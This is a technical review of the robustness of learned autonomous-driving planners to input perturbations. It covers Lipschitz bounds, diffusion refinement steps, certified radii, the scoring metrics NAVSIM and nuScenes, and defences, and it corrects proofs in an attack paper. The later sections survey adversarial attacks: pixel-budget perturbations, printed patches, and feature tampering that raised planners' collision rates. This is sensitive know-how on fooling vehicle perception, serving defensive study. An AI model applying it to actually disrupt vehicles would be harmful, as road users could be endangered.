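# Robustness of learned driving planners to input perturbations, and defences against them

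## How learned planners work and what can disturb their input

A learned driving planner is a neural network that turns camera images and measurements of the car's own motion into a trajectory, a list of positions for the car to pass through over the next few seconds. Engineers train such networks mostly on recordings of human driving. A perturbation is any change to the network's input, deliberate or accidental, that doesn't change the real scene. A few altered pixels, a wet lens or a camera that has slipped by a degree can change the planner's trajectory even though the safe path is still the same. Researchers who study robustness measure how much the trajectory changes and look for ways to prevent this.

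Older driving systems use separate programs to detect objects, predict their motion and plan a way around them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *VAD* that the planning program never receives the original images and so cannot correct detection errors. End-to-end planners join these stages into one network and train it with the final path as the goal. Joining the stages also means that a disturbance in the image can pass all the way through the network and affect the steering.

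### From camera frame to path

*DiffusionDrive*, by Liao, Chen and colleagues, describes a planner of the same name that serves as an example here. The planner crops and shrinks the images from three forward-facing cameras and joins them into one strip of 1,024 by 256 pixels. It also takes in a lidar scan, a set of distances measured by laser. The encoder, a part of the network, turns the strip into internal features, which are arrays of numbers that respond to things like lane edges and vehicles. The network then arranges this information as bird's-eye-view features, a map of the surroundings seen from above. This helps with planning because the gap between two cars on the map corresponds to a distance on the ground. The car's speed, its acceleration and a navigation command (left, straight or right) enter as a separate input.

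The planner then chooses from a fixed set of candidate trajectories, each with eight waypoints spaced half a second apart over four seconds. A scoring head, a learned part of the network, scores each candidate using the bird's-eye-view features, and the planner picks the one with the highest score. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) traced this chain through four recent planners and found no geometric or kinematic check after the final choice in any of them.

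### Three ways to produce the path

Some planners compute a single path directly instead of choosing among candidates, which is called regression. UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), represents the car itself with one internal vector. The network updates this vector with information from similar vectors for other road users and for the map, combines it with the navigation command, adds information from the bird's-eye-view features and computes the waypoints from the result. When the car drives, UniAD also adjusts the path numerically, keeping it close to the original but moving it further from the areas that the network predicts other road users will occupy. This gives some protection, but the occupancy forecast comes from the same bird's-eye-view features as the path, so a perturbation that removes a vehicle from the features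 may remove it from the forecast too.

VAD, the planner of Jiang and colleagues, also regresses one path. It replaces UniAD's dense grids with lines for lane dividers, road boundaries and the expected motion of other vehicles, and runs 2.5 times faster than UniAD. Three penalties, applied only during training, push its paths away from other road users and the road edge and into line with the lane direction. On the road, VAD uses the output of its last layer as the plan.

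Regression is known to work poorly when drivers have more than one good option. If half the drivers in the training data pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that minimises its average error tends to predict a path down the middle. Diffusion planners avoid this by producing several distinct paths. They start from noisy trajectories and remove the noise over K refinement steps. The standard method from robotics starts from pure noise and takes 20 steps. When Liao and colleagues tried it on an existing planner, the speed fell from 60 frames per second to 7, and different random starts converged on much the same path.

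DiffusionDrive therefore starts from 20 anchor paths, which come from clustering the human trajectories in the training data. It adds a little noise to each anchor and needs only two steps to remove the noise. At each step, the network reads the bird's-eye-view features at points along every path, then outputs a correction and a confidence score. The path with the highest confidence after the last step becomes the plan. The planner runs at 45 frames per second. Corrupted features enter this process at both steps.

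The GTRS family (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*) relies on a large vocabulary of paths fixed in advance. Several scoring heads rate each path for resemblance to human driving, collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, progress and lane keeping. As Bouzidi and colleagues stress, the collision score is a learned prediction from the bird's-eye-view features, not a calculation of whether two shapes overlap, so it can be wrong whenever those features are wrong.

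Published descriptions of GTRS disagree on the size of its vocabulary. Bouzidi and colleagues list 4,096 paths for the variant GTRS-DP, 8,192 for GTRS-Aug and 16,384 for GTRS-Dense. According to Li and colleagues, who built the system, DP is a diffusion generator that makes 100 proposals in 100 refinement steps. Dense trains on 16,384 paths, with a random half left out of each batch, but at inference it scores 8,192 of them plus the 100 proposals. Relating a planner's vulnerability to its vocabulary size therefore requires knowing which version was run.

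The designs should also fail differently. A regressed path shifts gradually as the features change, while a planner that chooses from a fixed vocabulary keeps the same path until another scores higher, then switches abruptly, possibly to another lane. DiffusionDrive can do both because it corrects paths continuously and then selects one.

### What can disturb the input

The most studied attack changes each pixel value by no more than a set limit, written ε. A common choice is 8/255, or 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which people rarely notice. To use such an attack on a real car, someone would have to intercept the camera feed between the lens and the network and find a pattern of changes that does harm. A white-box attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower each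 score. In a black-box attack the weights are unknown, and the attacker typically builds the pattern on a different network, hoping it will also work on the target. White-box results are the right basis for a defender's worst case, but they overstate what an attacker without access to the weights could do. Bouzidi and colleagues needed one to two seconds on a consumer graphics card to craft each pattern, which is too slow to make a new one for every frame in a moving car, though an attacker can also prepare a single pattern in advance and add it to every frame.

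Printed patches need no access to the car's electronics. The attacker controls a surface that the camera will pass, such as the back of another vehicle, and can use any colours, so the constraint is the patch's area rather than how much each pixel changes. The patch has to work from many angles and distances, and the attacker must design it beforehand using the planner's weights or a good substitute. Bouzidi and colleagues tested patches half the height and half the width of a nearby vehicle's outline, but they pasted them digitally into recorded images, so the tests leave out the effects of printing, glare and dirt.

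Sensor noise and weather disturb the input without an attacker. Random noise pushes the scores in no particular direction, so it usually does less harm than a pattern of the same size that follows the gradient. Weather, however, is not limited to a fixed budget, and fog or low sun can shift most pixels by far more than 8 levels.

Calibration errors are errors in the recorded position or direction of a camera. The encoder needs this geometry, either given explicitly or learned in training, to place what the image shows on a top-down map. A camera that points one degree off its recorded direction misplaces a pedestrian 30 m ahead by about half a metre. Timing errors have a similar effect. At 15 m/s, an image that arrives a tenth of a second late shows the road from 1.5 m further back. In *NAVSIM*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) acknowledge small errors in camera parameters and noise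 in vehicle positions in the recordings behind their benchmark, and suspect that the benchmark may favour planners that tolerate them. GTRS-Aug addresses a related problem by rotating the camera view sideways during training and rotating the correct answers to match.

Last, the car's own state can be wrong, through a bad speed reading or a faulty navigation command. Planners rely on these few inputs more than one might expect. Dauner and colleagues trained a small network that received speed, acceleration and the command but no images, and it scored 65.6 out of 100 on their benchmark, against 84.0 for TransFuser, a well-known planner with cameras and lidar. TransFuser lost only about two points without speed and acceleration. On another dataset, giving VAD the car's state reduced its average distance from the human path from 0.72 to 0.37 m. An attacker needs access to the car's sensors or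 internal network to falsify these readings, but may not need the planner's weights, because a false speed can do damage even if it isn't computed from the planner's gradients.

### Magnification and margin

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Formally, it is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. With L = 50, for example, an input change of 0.03 can change the output by at most 1.5.

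The double bars stand for a measure of size. For the encoder, Bouzidi and colleagues measure the image change by its largest pixel change, and the feature change by the square root of the sum of squared changes over all features. A constant in these units grows with the number of features, so it can't be meaningfully compared with one from a study that measures the two changes differently. The constant is also an upper bound over all possible inputs, so a network with a very large L can still respond mildly to every image it meets on the road.

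The margin is the difference in score between the chosen candidate path and a rival. If a safe path scores 2.3 and an unsafe one 2.1, the margin is 0.2, and a perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.11 and raises the second by 0.11 switches the choice. Safety depends on the margin to the highest-scoring unsafe candidate, which may rank far down the list. A small margin is not dangerous in itself, because a vocabulary of 16,384 paths contains many near-duplicates with near-equal scores, and a switch between two of them moves the car by centimetres.

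### How tests score a plan

An open-loop test compares a plan with a recording. For years, camera-based planners were usually tested this way on nuScenes, a collection of 20-second drives recorded with six cameras. The main measure is L2 error, the distance in metres between the planned position and the position the human driver reached, usually averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead. Another measure is collision rate, the percentage of plans that would overlap another road user in the recording.

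A plan with a low L2 error can still be dangerous. Suppose the human driver passed a parked van at 10 m/s with 0.4 m to spare. One plan matches the recording at one and three seconds, but at two seconds, beside the van, it is 0.6 m closer to the van than the human was. It hits the van, but its average error is only 0.2 m. Another plan follows the human's line 10% more slowly and passes safely. It falls 1, 2 and then 3 m behind the recording, so its average error is 2 m, ten times that of the plan that crashes.

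Planners with similar L2 errors can have very different collision rates. In a comparison on the nuScenes dataset by Liao and colleagues, UniAD has an L2 error of 0.73 m and a collision rate of 0.61%, while VAD has an error of 0.72 m and a collision rate of 0.22%. Results for the same planner also vary between papers. Jiang and colleagues give UniAD an error of 1.03 m and a collision rate of 0.31% on nuScenes. The dataset has no standard planning measures, and research groups wrote their own evaluation code, so figures can be safely compared only within one table. nuScenes is also a limited test of planning, because about three quarters of its scenes involve trivial straight driving.

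NAVSIM, the benchmark of Dauner and colleagues, was a response to these faults. It draws on nuPlan, a much larger collection of recorded driving, and drops scenes where simply holding speed and direction would do well. That leaves about 103,000 scenes for training and 12,000 for testing. The planner receives one moment of real sensor data and commits to a four-second path. A simulated car follows that path while all other traffic repeats its recorded motion. The result is the PDM score, named after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model:

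PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car is at fault in a collision with a road user, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is progress along the route, as a fraction of what the rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC drops from 1 to 0 if, at any moment, the car would collide within a set time by continuing straight at its current speed. C stands for comfort and depends on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A plan with 80% progress and everything else perfect scores 0.92. If a perturbation makes the car follow the one ahead too closely, TTC becomes 0 and the score falls to 0.50. If it makes the car leave the drivable area, the score falls to 0.

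Many papers multiply the score by 100. On that scale, human drivers score 94.8, DiffusionDrive 88.1 and a car that holds its speed and direction 20.6. Three training runs of TransFuser that differed only in random seed scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4, so a half-point drop in clean accuracy (planning quality on unaltered inputs) after adding a defence may be due to chance. Collision rate on NAVSIM is the share of scenes with an at-fault collision. The attack success rate that Bouzidi and colleagues report counts any drop in PDM score as a success.

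NAVSIM queries the planner only once per scene. According to *S2Planner* (2026), the score therefore measures one proposed trajectory against a fixed future in which no other driver reacts. Errors cannot build up, because the planner never has to drive on from where its first mistake put the car. Dauner and colleagues found that, across 151 planners, the PDM score tracked results in longer simulations better than a score based on distance from the human path, but they warn that a high PDM score does not guarantee good driving in those simulations.

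NAVSIM v2 narrows the gap with a second stage. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) generate artificial camera views in advance from positions near where a plan might end, run the planner again on those views, and give the most weight to the ones closest to the first plan's actual endpoint. The extended PDM score combines both stages and adds terms for traffic rules and comfort. Starting the car from a shifted position is not strictly a perturbation, because the correct path changes too. But the artificial images contain blur and distortion, as Li and colleagues note, so a low second-stage score can reflect the new position, the poor image quality, or both.

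In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the car, and the next input depends on the car's new position. nuPlan has a closed-loop simulator, with 15-second runs and ten new plans per second, but it gives planners the true positions of other road users instead of camera images, so it cannot be used to test image perturbations. The CARLA simulator renders camera views with computer graphics, though they look noticeably unlike real ones. Bench2Drive runs on CARLA and consists of 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of traffic situation. *DriveDPO* (2025) explains Bench2Drive's two main measures, the driving score and the success rate. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each violation. For example, completing 90% of a route with a penalty factor of 0.6 gives a score of 54 out of 100. The success rate counts only drives that reach the destination in time without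 any violation.

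## What can be proved about how far a perturbation moves the plan

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a planner's parts gives a limit on how far a perturbation can move its path. If no pixel changes by more than ε, and the encoder magnifies changes by at most L_E, then the bird's-eye-view features change by at most L_E × ε. If the rest of the planner, the decoder, magnifies feature changes by at most A, then

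change in path ≤ A × L_E × ε.

Bouzidi and colleagues derive a bound of this form in the appendix to their attack study, where they call A the decoder amplification factor. They measure the change in the path as the square root of the sum of the squared waypoint displacements. With eight waypoints, a change of 1 m could mean that one waypoint moved 1 m or that all eight moved 0.35 m each.

The formula gives an upper bound that covers every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. A small bound proves that the plan is stable, but a large one doesn't show that any attack can move the plan far. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made this point about image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example". Bouzidi and colleagues sometimes treat a large bound as evidence of a large change, so some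 of their conclusions need correcting.

### The encoder

An encoder is a chain of layers, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). Most activation functions have a constant of 1. Fifty layers that each stretch their input by a factor of up to 1.2 could together stretch it by a factor of up to about 9,100.

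Real encoders probably stay well below such products. To reach 9,100, a change would have to leave each layer in the direction that the next layer stretches most. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) warns that the product grows exponentially with depth and may be pessimistic, since the slopes near a given input can be much smaller. The direction of a change also matters a great deal in practice. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 still left about half of the answers correct, while designed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 fooled the target network every time.

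Most recent planners contain attention layers, which also make a bound harder to compute. These layers multiply the input by itself, so their slope has no upper limit as the input grows, and Brau and colleagues note that they strictly have no Lipschitz constant. Pixel values stay within a fixed range, so a planner with attention still has a finite constant over all possible images, but multiplying standard values for each layer won't give it. DiffusionDrive uses attention in its decoder and takes its perception modules from TransFuser, which also contains attention layers.

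### Following a change through the refinement steps

For a diffusion planner, A depends on the K refinement steps. In the standard method, the network receives the current noisy path and the features and estimates the noise in the path. The planner subtracts part of that estimate from the path and divides the result by √α_k, where α_k is slightly below 1 and is specific to step k. The product α_1 × … × α_k, written ᾱ_k, measures how much of the clean path is present in the noisy one when k steps remain.

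Bouzidi and colleagues compare two runs that start from the same random noise, one with clean features and one with perturbed features. Let z be the size of the feature change and D_k the distance between the two paths when k steps remain. At the start the paths are identical, so D_K = 0. Each step then changes the distance in three ways. Dividing by √α_k enlarges the existing distance, the noise estimate changes because the path is different, and it changes again because the features are different. The triangle inequality says that the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, which gives

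D_{k−1} ≤ A_k × D_k + B_k × z

A_k = (1 + (1 − α_k) × L_τ / √(1 − ᾱ_k)) / √α_k

B_k = (1 − α_k) × L_Z / √(α_k × (1 − ᾱ_k)).

Here L_τ and L_Z are the Lipschitz constants of the noise estimate with respect to the path and to the features. Applying the inequality once for each step gives the limit on the final change:

- K = 1: B_1 × z
- K = 2: (B_1 + A_1 × B_2) × z
- K = 3: (B_1 + A_1 × B_2 + A_1 × A_2 × B_3) × z

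Each additional step adds a term, and each new term contains one more factor A. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that if every A_k is at least 1 + η, for some η above zero, the deviation grows exponentially with K. Their proof shows only that the upper limit on the deviation grows, and the actual deviation can stay anywhere below that limit. The condition also can't distinguish fragile planners from stable ones, because α_k is below 1, which makes A_k greater than 1 for every network, even one whose noise estimate ignores the current path. The appendix reports deviations of 2 to 5 m with 20 steps, but results at a single value of K can't show how the deviation changes with K.

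A case simple enough to solve exactly shows how misleading the limit can be. Suppose that each set of features has only one correct path, that the network always estimates the noise exactly, and that α is 0.9 at every step. A perturbation then changes the features so that the correct path moves by 1 m.

| Refinement steps K | Real shift of the path | Limit from the recurrence | Limit with the same L_τ and L_Z at all steps |
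|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 2 | 1.00 m | 2.05 m | 2.53 m |
| 3 | 1.00 m | 3.18 m | 4.86 m |

The third column uses the exact constants for each step. The last column follows Bouzidi and colleagues in using one value of L_τ and one of L_Z for the whole process, which makes the limit even looser.

With K = 2, the first step moves the path by 0.50 m. In the final step, division by √α multiplies this difference by 1.05. But the noise estimate has also changed because the path has moved, and subtracting it removes 1.05 times the same difference. The two terms cancel, and the path ends exactly 1 m from where it would have been. Applying the triangle inequality drops the minus sign, and with it the denoiser's pull towards its target. The two factors then add to 2.11 (each is rounded to 1.05 here), and multiplying by 0.50 m and adding the 1 m gives 2.05 m.

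We can solve the problem here by writing the recurrence in terms of the clean path that the network predicts, instead of the noise. The two forms are equivalent, since either prediction can be computed from the other. But an ideal denoiser with one destination predicts the same clean path wherever the current path lies, so there is no minus sign for the bound to drop. The limit becomes exactly 1 m for every K. The growth in the table therefore comes from how the bound is written, not from the planner.

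### Evidence on whether errors grow

A trained network is not an ideal denoiser, so real errors may still grow. If each step multiplies the existing difference by a factor a below 1 and adds at most b, the difference never exceeds b / (1 − a), however many steps there are. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.5 m, the limits are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.88 m after one, two and three steps, and never pass 1 m.

Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues (2026), in *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, work out when the sampling process shrinks differences in this way. Their condition uses the Jacobian of the noise estimate, which is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the path. The largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian's symmetric part must stay below a value set by the noise schedule. They add a training penalty that lowers this eigenvalue, and the resulting policies often did better than ordinary diffusion policies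 on robot tasks, especially with little training data. They warn that too strong a penalty could cause mode collapse, where the network produces one path when it should offer several.

Their theorem keeps the features fixed, so it applies to sampling errors and differences in the starting noise. The effect of a camera perturbation is harder to remove, because the altered features enter again at every step. Contraction can stop the earlier effects from accumulating, but it can't undo the shift in the plan that the sampler converges to. *Contractive Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) had also found that contraction limits the spread of errors. It analysed samplers that add fresh noise at each step and left open whether the result carries over to deterministic ones, such as the DDIM sampler in DiffusionDrive.

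*Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models* (2025) offers evidence that errors may instead grow. It derives a recurrence for DDIM that keeps the minus sign, then reports measurements on diffusion models sped up by rounding their numbers or reusing earlier results. The largest factor by which a step could magnify an existing error was above 1 throughout the process. This doesn't quite prove growth, since the factor refers to the worst direction and the actual errors may point elsewhere. It does show that real networks lack the perfect cancellation of the one-destination example.

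The theory is unsettled. *On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models* (2023) criticises earlier work for inferring error growth solely from the fact that the steps form a chain, and *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score* (2026) says its basic causes are still poorly understood. *STEP* (2026) reports a large theoretical Lipschitz constant for a robot policy, along with estimates from measured gradients, and concludes that neither can confirm that denoising converges.

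### Two possible destinations

Growth with K can be real when a scene offers two good options. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) examines the simplest case, a dataset of two points, −1 and 1. At high noise levels, denoising pulls every sample towards 0. Once the noise falls below a critical level, 0 becomes unstable and each sample moves to one side or the other. For the same model, *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) shows that sensitivity to small fluctuations becomes infinite at this critical level.

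In driving terms, −1 could mean passing an obstacle on the left and 1 passing it on the right. An ideal denoiser at position x then predicts

tanh(√ᾱ × x / (1 − ᾱ) + h),

where h is half the logarithm of the odds in favour of the right. Suppose that the clean features put the chance of "right" at 47.5% and the perturbed features put it at 52.5%, so that h changes from −0.05 to 0.05. Start both runs exactly in the middle, at x = 0 and ᾱ = 0.5, and use the DDIM sampler. After one step the two results are 0.10 apart. With two steps (stopping at ᾱ = 0.9 on the way) they are 0.67 apart, and with three (stopping at 0.8 and 0.95) they are 1.89 apart. With more steps the difference approaches 2, the whole distance between left and right.

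If the two runs start at x = 1 instead, they end 0.02 apart after one step and in practically the same place after two. Extra steps therefore magnify a perturbation near the dividing line and erase it elsewhere, so an average over many scenes could hide both effects.

Using a single step doesn't make the central start safe either, because it leaves both runs within 0.05 of the middle, where the obstacle is. The shift is small because the planner has not yet chosen a side.

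With more than two options, there are more branching points. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025) describes generation as a decision tree in which each branch separates two groups of data points. A planner at a busy junction might first separate turning from going straight, and later separate two lanes. At each split, a small change in the features could affect the plan.

### The proof and DiffusionDrive use different samplers

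Bouzidi and colleagues apply their diffusion theorem to DiffusionDrive, but this planner, built by Liao and colleagues, differs from the one in the proof. The proof assumes that the path starts as pure noise and that the network estimates this noise. DiffusionDrive starts from noisy anchors that use only the last 50 of 1,000 noise levels, and its network predicts the clean path. In training, the network learns to turn a noisy anchor into the human driver's path, whereas standard denoising would recover the original anchor.

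A recurrence for DiffusionDrive's kind of sampler is easy to derive. Each DDIM step keeps a fraction of the current path and adds a share s of the predicted clean path, and the last step outputs the prediction itself. Let P_τ and P_Z be the Lipschitz constants of the prediction with respect to the current path and the features. For two steps,

change in path ≤ P_Z × (1 + s × P_τ) × z.

For example, if ᾱ is 0.90 at the start and 0.95 after one step, s is about 0.30. The second step then raises the limit by 30% if P_τ is 1, and does not raise it if P_τ is 0. Which value P_τ is closer to depends on training. DiffusionDrive's network outputs a correction to the noisy path, so P_τ would be 1 if the correction stayed the same when the path moved. An ideal correction would cancel the movement, making P_τ 0.

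Counting refinement steps also understates how often the planner uses the features. Each of DiffusionDrive's two steps runs two decoder layers in sequence, and both layers read the features, so the constants P_τ and P_Z have to cover both.

A more serious gap is that the theorem covers only a single path from start to finish, while DiffusionDrive chooses among 20. A perturbation might move each path by only a few centimetres but change which one is chosen, and so move the plan by several metres. The anchors probably help with the branching problem, since each starts near one option, but the choice between left and right still depends on the confidence scores.

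### When one candidate overtakes another

The condition for a switch follows from the margin. Let m be the margin between the chosen candidate and an unsafe rival, and let L_S be a Lipschitz constant that holds for the score of every candidate. A feature change of size z can lower the chosen candidate's score by at most L_S × z and raise the rival's by at most the same amount. The margin therefore falls by at most 2 × L_S × z, and the rival can only overtake if

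2 × L_S × z > m.

Bouzidi and colleagues also state this condition, but they call it sufficient, meaning that any feature change of that size would cause a switch. Their inequalities show only that it is necessary. The Lipschitz constant gives an upper bound on how much the rival's score can rise, but they use it in the proof as a lower bound. A perturbation can change the features considerably without changing the ones that separate the two candidates, which leaves the margin the same. This fits one of their attack results, in which a perturbation designed only to change the encoder's features barely changed DiffusionDrive's driving score.

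The correction reverses the meaning of a formula that they derive from the condition. Since z is at most L_E × ε, no switch can occur while ε is below

r = m / (2 × L_S × L_E).

The value r is a lower bound on the budget an attacker needs, although Bouzidi and colleagues present it as an upper bound. The attacker may need much more than r, but a perturbation smaller than r provably can't switch the choice to that rival, which makes r a certified radius. For example, with a margin of 0.2, a scorer constant of 0.05 and an encoder constant of 50, r is 0.04, which exceeds the common budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). If the encoder constant is 500, r falls to 0.004, or about one brightness level out of 255. The planner may still withstand perturbations of 8/255, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

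The certificate only has to show that no unsafe candidate can rank above the original choice, since the result is still safe if the planner switches to another safe path. Researchers can identify the unsafe candidates from a labelled recording, but a car on the road has to rely on its own predictions. Brau and colleagues emphasise that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the planner has already chosen a path into a wall, a large certified radius means that it will keep choosing that path even when its input is heavily perturbed.

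### Getting a larger radius from the same network

The factor of 2 comes from treating the two scores separately. For image classifiers, *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves that the answer can't change if the margin is at least √2 × L × the size of the perturbation. L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, and changes are measured by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squares). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) and Brau and colleagues extend the result to other measures of size. The factor is 2 again if changes in both the input and the scores are measured by their largest single entry.

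The smaller factor doesn't necessarily help a planner. A list of 8,192 scores can change by up to √8,192, or about 90, times as much as any single score in it, so L may be far larger than L_S. A better option is to bound the difference between two scores directly, as *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) does for classifiers. If fog lowers the scores of two candidates by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change, but a bound based on a separate constant for each score still includes that drop as a possible change in their ranking.

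The constant can also be local, holding only for images near the current one. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) derives a radius from the steepest slope within a chosen distance of the current image. The result is valid only within that distance, so the certified radius is the smaller of the chosen distance and the value from the formula. But the local constant has to be recomputed for each new image, and a planner in a moving car has little time for this.

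Any constant used must be an upper limit. The steepest slope found on test images is only a lower limit on the true constant, and dividing by it gives a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues note that the usual quick method for finding the largest singular value has the same fault, because it approaches the true value from below. They also describe flaws in the published code of one certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a distance within which attacks succeeded.

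### Why a wide margin can be worthless

r depends only on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constants. Multiplying all scores by 10 doesn't change the car's choices. It makes every margin and L_S ten times as large, so r doesn't change either.

Brau and colleagues give an example from image classification. For one small photograph, a standard network had a margin of 10.2, but a Euclidean change of about 0.07 was enough to remove it. A second network, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same photograph, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34 by the √2 formula. The second network's margin was 30 times smaller, but it provably withstood more than three times the change that removed the first network's margin.

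The same reasoning applies to the combined bound for planners that score fixed candidates. Bouzidi and colleagues set A to the greatest distance between the chosen path and any unsafe candidate, divided by r = m / (2 × L_S), where m is the smallest margin to an unsafe candidate. The limit on the path change therefore grows in proportion to ε, but the actual path changes by jumping from one candidate to another. Suppose that r is 2/255 and the most distant unsafe candidate is 6 m away. At ε = 1/255, no unsafe candidate can win, although the bound allows a change of 3 m. At ε = 8/255, it allows 24 m, four times the distance to the most distant unsafe candidate.

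The formula can also give too low a limit because it considers only unsafe candidates. A switch to a safe but distant path, such as a change to an empty lane, can exceed that limit. Including every rival candidate in both the distance and the margin fixes the error but makes the limit much weaker, because of the near-duplicates. For fixed candidates, the certified radius is more informative.

### Which defence lowers which term

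Bouzidi and colleagues use their bound to suggest several defences. Spectral normalisation, the best known, divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value so the layer can't magnify changes. The table shows which quantity each defence acts on and the conditions under which the formulas would guarantee an improvement.

| Defence | Quantity it changes | Condition for a guaranteed improvement |
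|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation or other Lipschitz constraints on the encoder | Lowers L_E | Margins must shrink by a smaller factor than L_E, with L_S unchanged |
| Fewer refinement steps | Removes terms from the recurrence | The new limit must be small enough to keep the path safe |
| Training the denoiser to tolerate perturbed features | Lowers L_Z or P_Z | Needs a proven limit on the constant as well as good test results |
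| Training for wider margins | Raises m | L_S and L_E together must grow by a smaller factor than m |
| A geometric or kinematic filter after the choice | None of them | The filter needs accurate positions of obstacles and road edges |

The scoring head can easily undo a constraint on the encoder alone. Suppose spectral normalisation lowers L_E from 500 to 50 and the features shrink tenfold as a result. The scoring head can learn to multiply them by 10, which restores the old margins but also raises L_S tenfold, so the certified radius stays the same. The constraint therefore has to cover the scoring head too, and training has to keep the margins wide under it. Brau and colleagues warn that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have certified radii close to zero if it was trained without regard to the margin. For a planner, a suitable training penalty would apply whenever the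 margin to an unsafe candidate fell below 2 × L_S × L_E × ε.

The bound can overstate the benefit of using fewer refinement steps. In the one-destination example, changing K had no effect on the real shift, which depended on how far the features moved the destination. Lowering P_Z, the response of the predicted path to the features, would reduce that shift directly. But the planner also needs the features to detect real obstacles. If a pedestrian steps out and the features change by no more than they would under an attack, a planner that provably does not respond to changes that small will not respond to the pedestrian either.

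Bouzidi and colleagues expect constraints on the encoder, fewer steps and wider margins each to reduce planning quality somewhat. They think a filter would largely avoid this loss, as long as it has a reliable source of geometric information. A filter doesn't change any constant in the bound, because it acts after the network has chosen a path. Like UniAD's path adjustment, it could fail when the planner does if both relied on the same features.

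Their list doesn't include adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs altered to make it fail. Adversarial training may well make a planner harder to fool, but it doesn't give a proven value for any of the constants. Brau and colleagues explain that the training only approximates the worst perturbation for each example, so researchers can measure the resulting robustness only against known attacks.

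## Attack experiments on recorded driving

A Lipschitz bound gives an upper bound on the damage a perturbation can do, while attack experiments give a lower bound on the worst case. If a perturbation within the budget makes a planner choose a path into another car, no valid certificate can cover that scene at that budget. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one might succeed.

### From steering networks to full planners

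Early attacks on end-to-end driving targeted networks that turn an image directly into steering and acceleration commands. *UniAda* (2026), first published in a journal in 2024, attacks three such networks by adding one fixed pattern to every image. The pattern disturbs steering and acceleration together and increased the steering error by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than the closest competing method did.

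UniAD is a more complex target, because it tracks vehicles, maps the road and forecasts motion before it plans. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, 2024) attacked it on nuScenes recordings by changing each pixel by up to 8 levels. Patterns computed separately for each image raised UniAD's average L2 error from 1.09 to 2.90 m and its collision rate from 0.32% to 2.27%. A single pattern for all images raised them only to 1.31 m and 0.45%. When the researchers also altered the internal features passed between UniAD's parts, the error reached 5.37 m and the collision rate 4.33%. An attacker would need access to the running network to alter those features, so these last two figures don't apply to disturbances that arrive through the camera.

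The image attack also made UniAD's forecast of the areas that other road users will occupy less accurate. Close to the car, the overlap between forecast and truth fell from 64% to 25%. UniAD uses this forecast to adjust its path, so the attack weakens that protection too.

*RobustE2E* (2024) tests UniAD and ST-P3, an older camera-only planner. Six attacks, one of which also altered internal features, raised UniAD's L2 error from 1.08 to 1.72 m on average and ST-P3's from 1.58 to 2.88 m. Another experiment on UniAD compared noise designed to spoil an intermediate task, such as tracking, with noise designed to spoil the final plan. The task-directed noise raised the average error of the motion forecasts by 2.32 m, compared with 0.19 m for the plan-directed noise, but the plan-directed noise damaged the plan more. A planner can apparently tolerate large errors about things that don't affect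 its path.

The earlier attacks on UniAD and VAD did not test planners that choose among scored candidates. Bouzidi and colleagues describe these attacks as stopping at failures of perception, which is not quite right, since Wang and colleagues also measured planning errors and collisions.

Some newer attacks alter the scenery in an image rather than individual pixels. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) does this by perturbing the internal representation of an image generator. Its main target is MapTR, a network that draws a road map from camera images. In one example, a conventional path planner that relied on MapTR's map swerved to avoid a road boundary that didn't exist. The paper also includes a black-box case study on VAD. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes ADvLM, an attack on driving models that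 process language as well as images. ADvLM is designed to keep working when the wording of the instructions changes and as the view changes from frame to frame.

### DERAIL's main result

Bouzidi and colleagues built DERAIL, an attack on planners with a scoring head. They tested it on NAVSIM recordings against DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS. The attacker knows all the weights but can change only the front camera image, by at most 8/255. The side cameras, the car's own state and DiffusionDrive's lidar scan stay unchanged.

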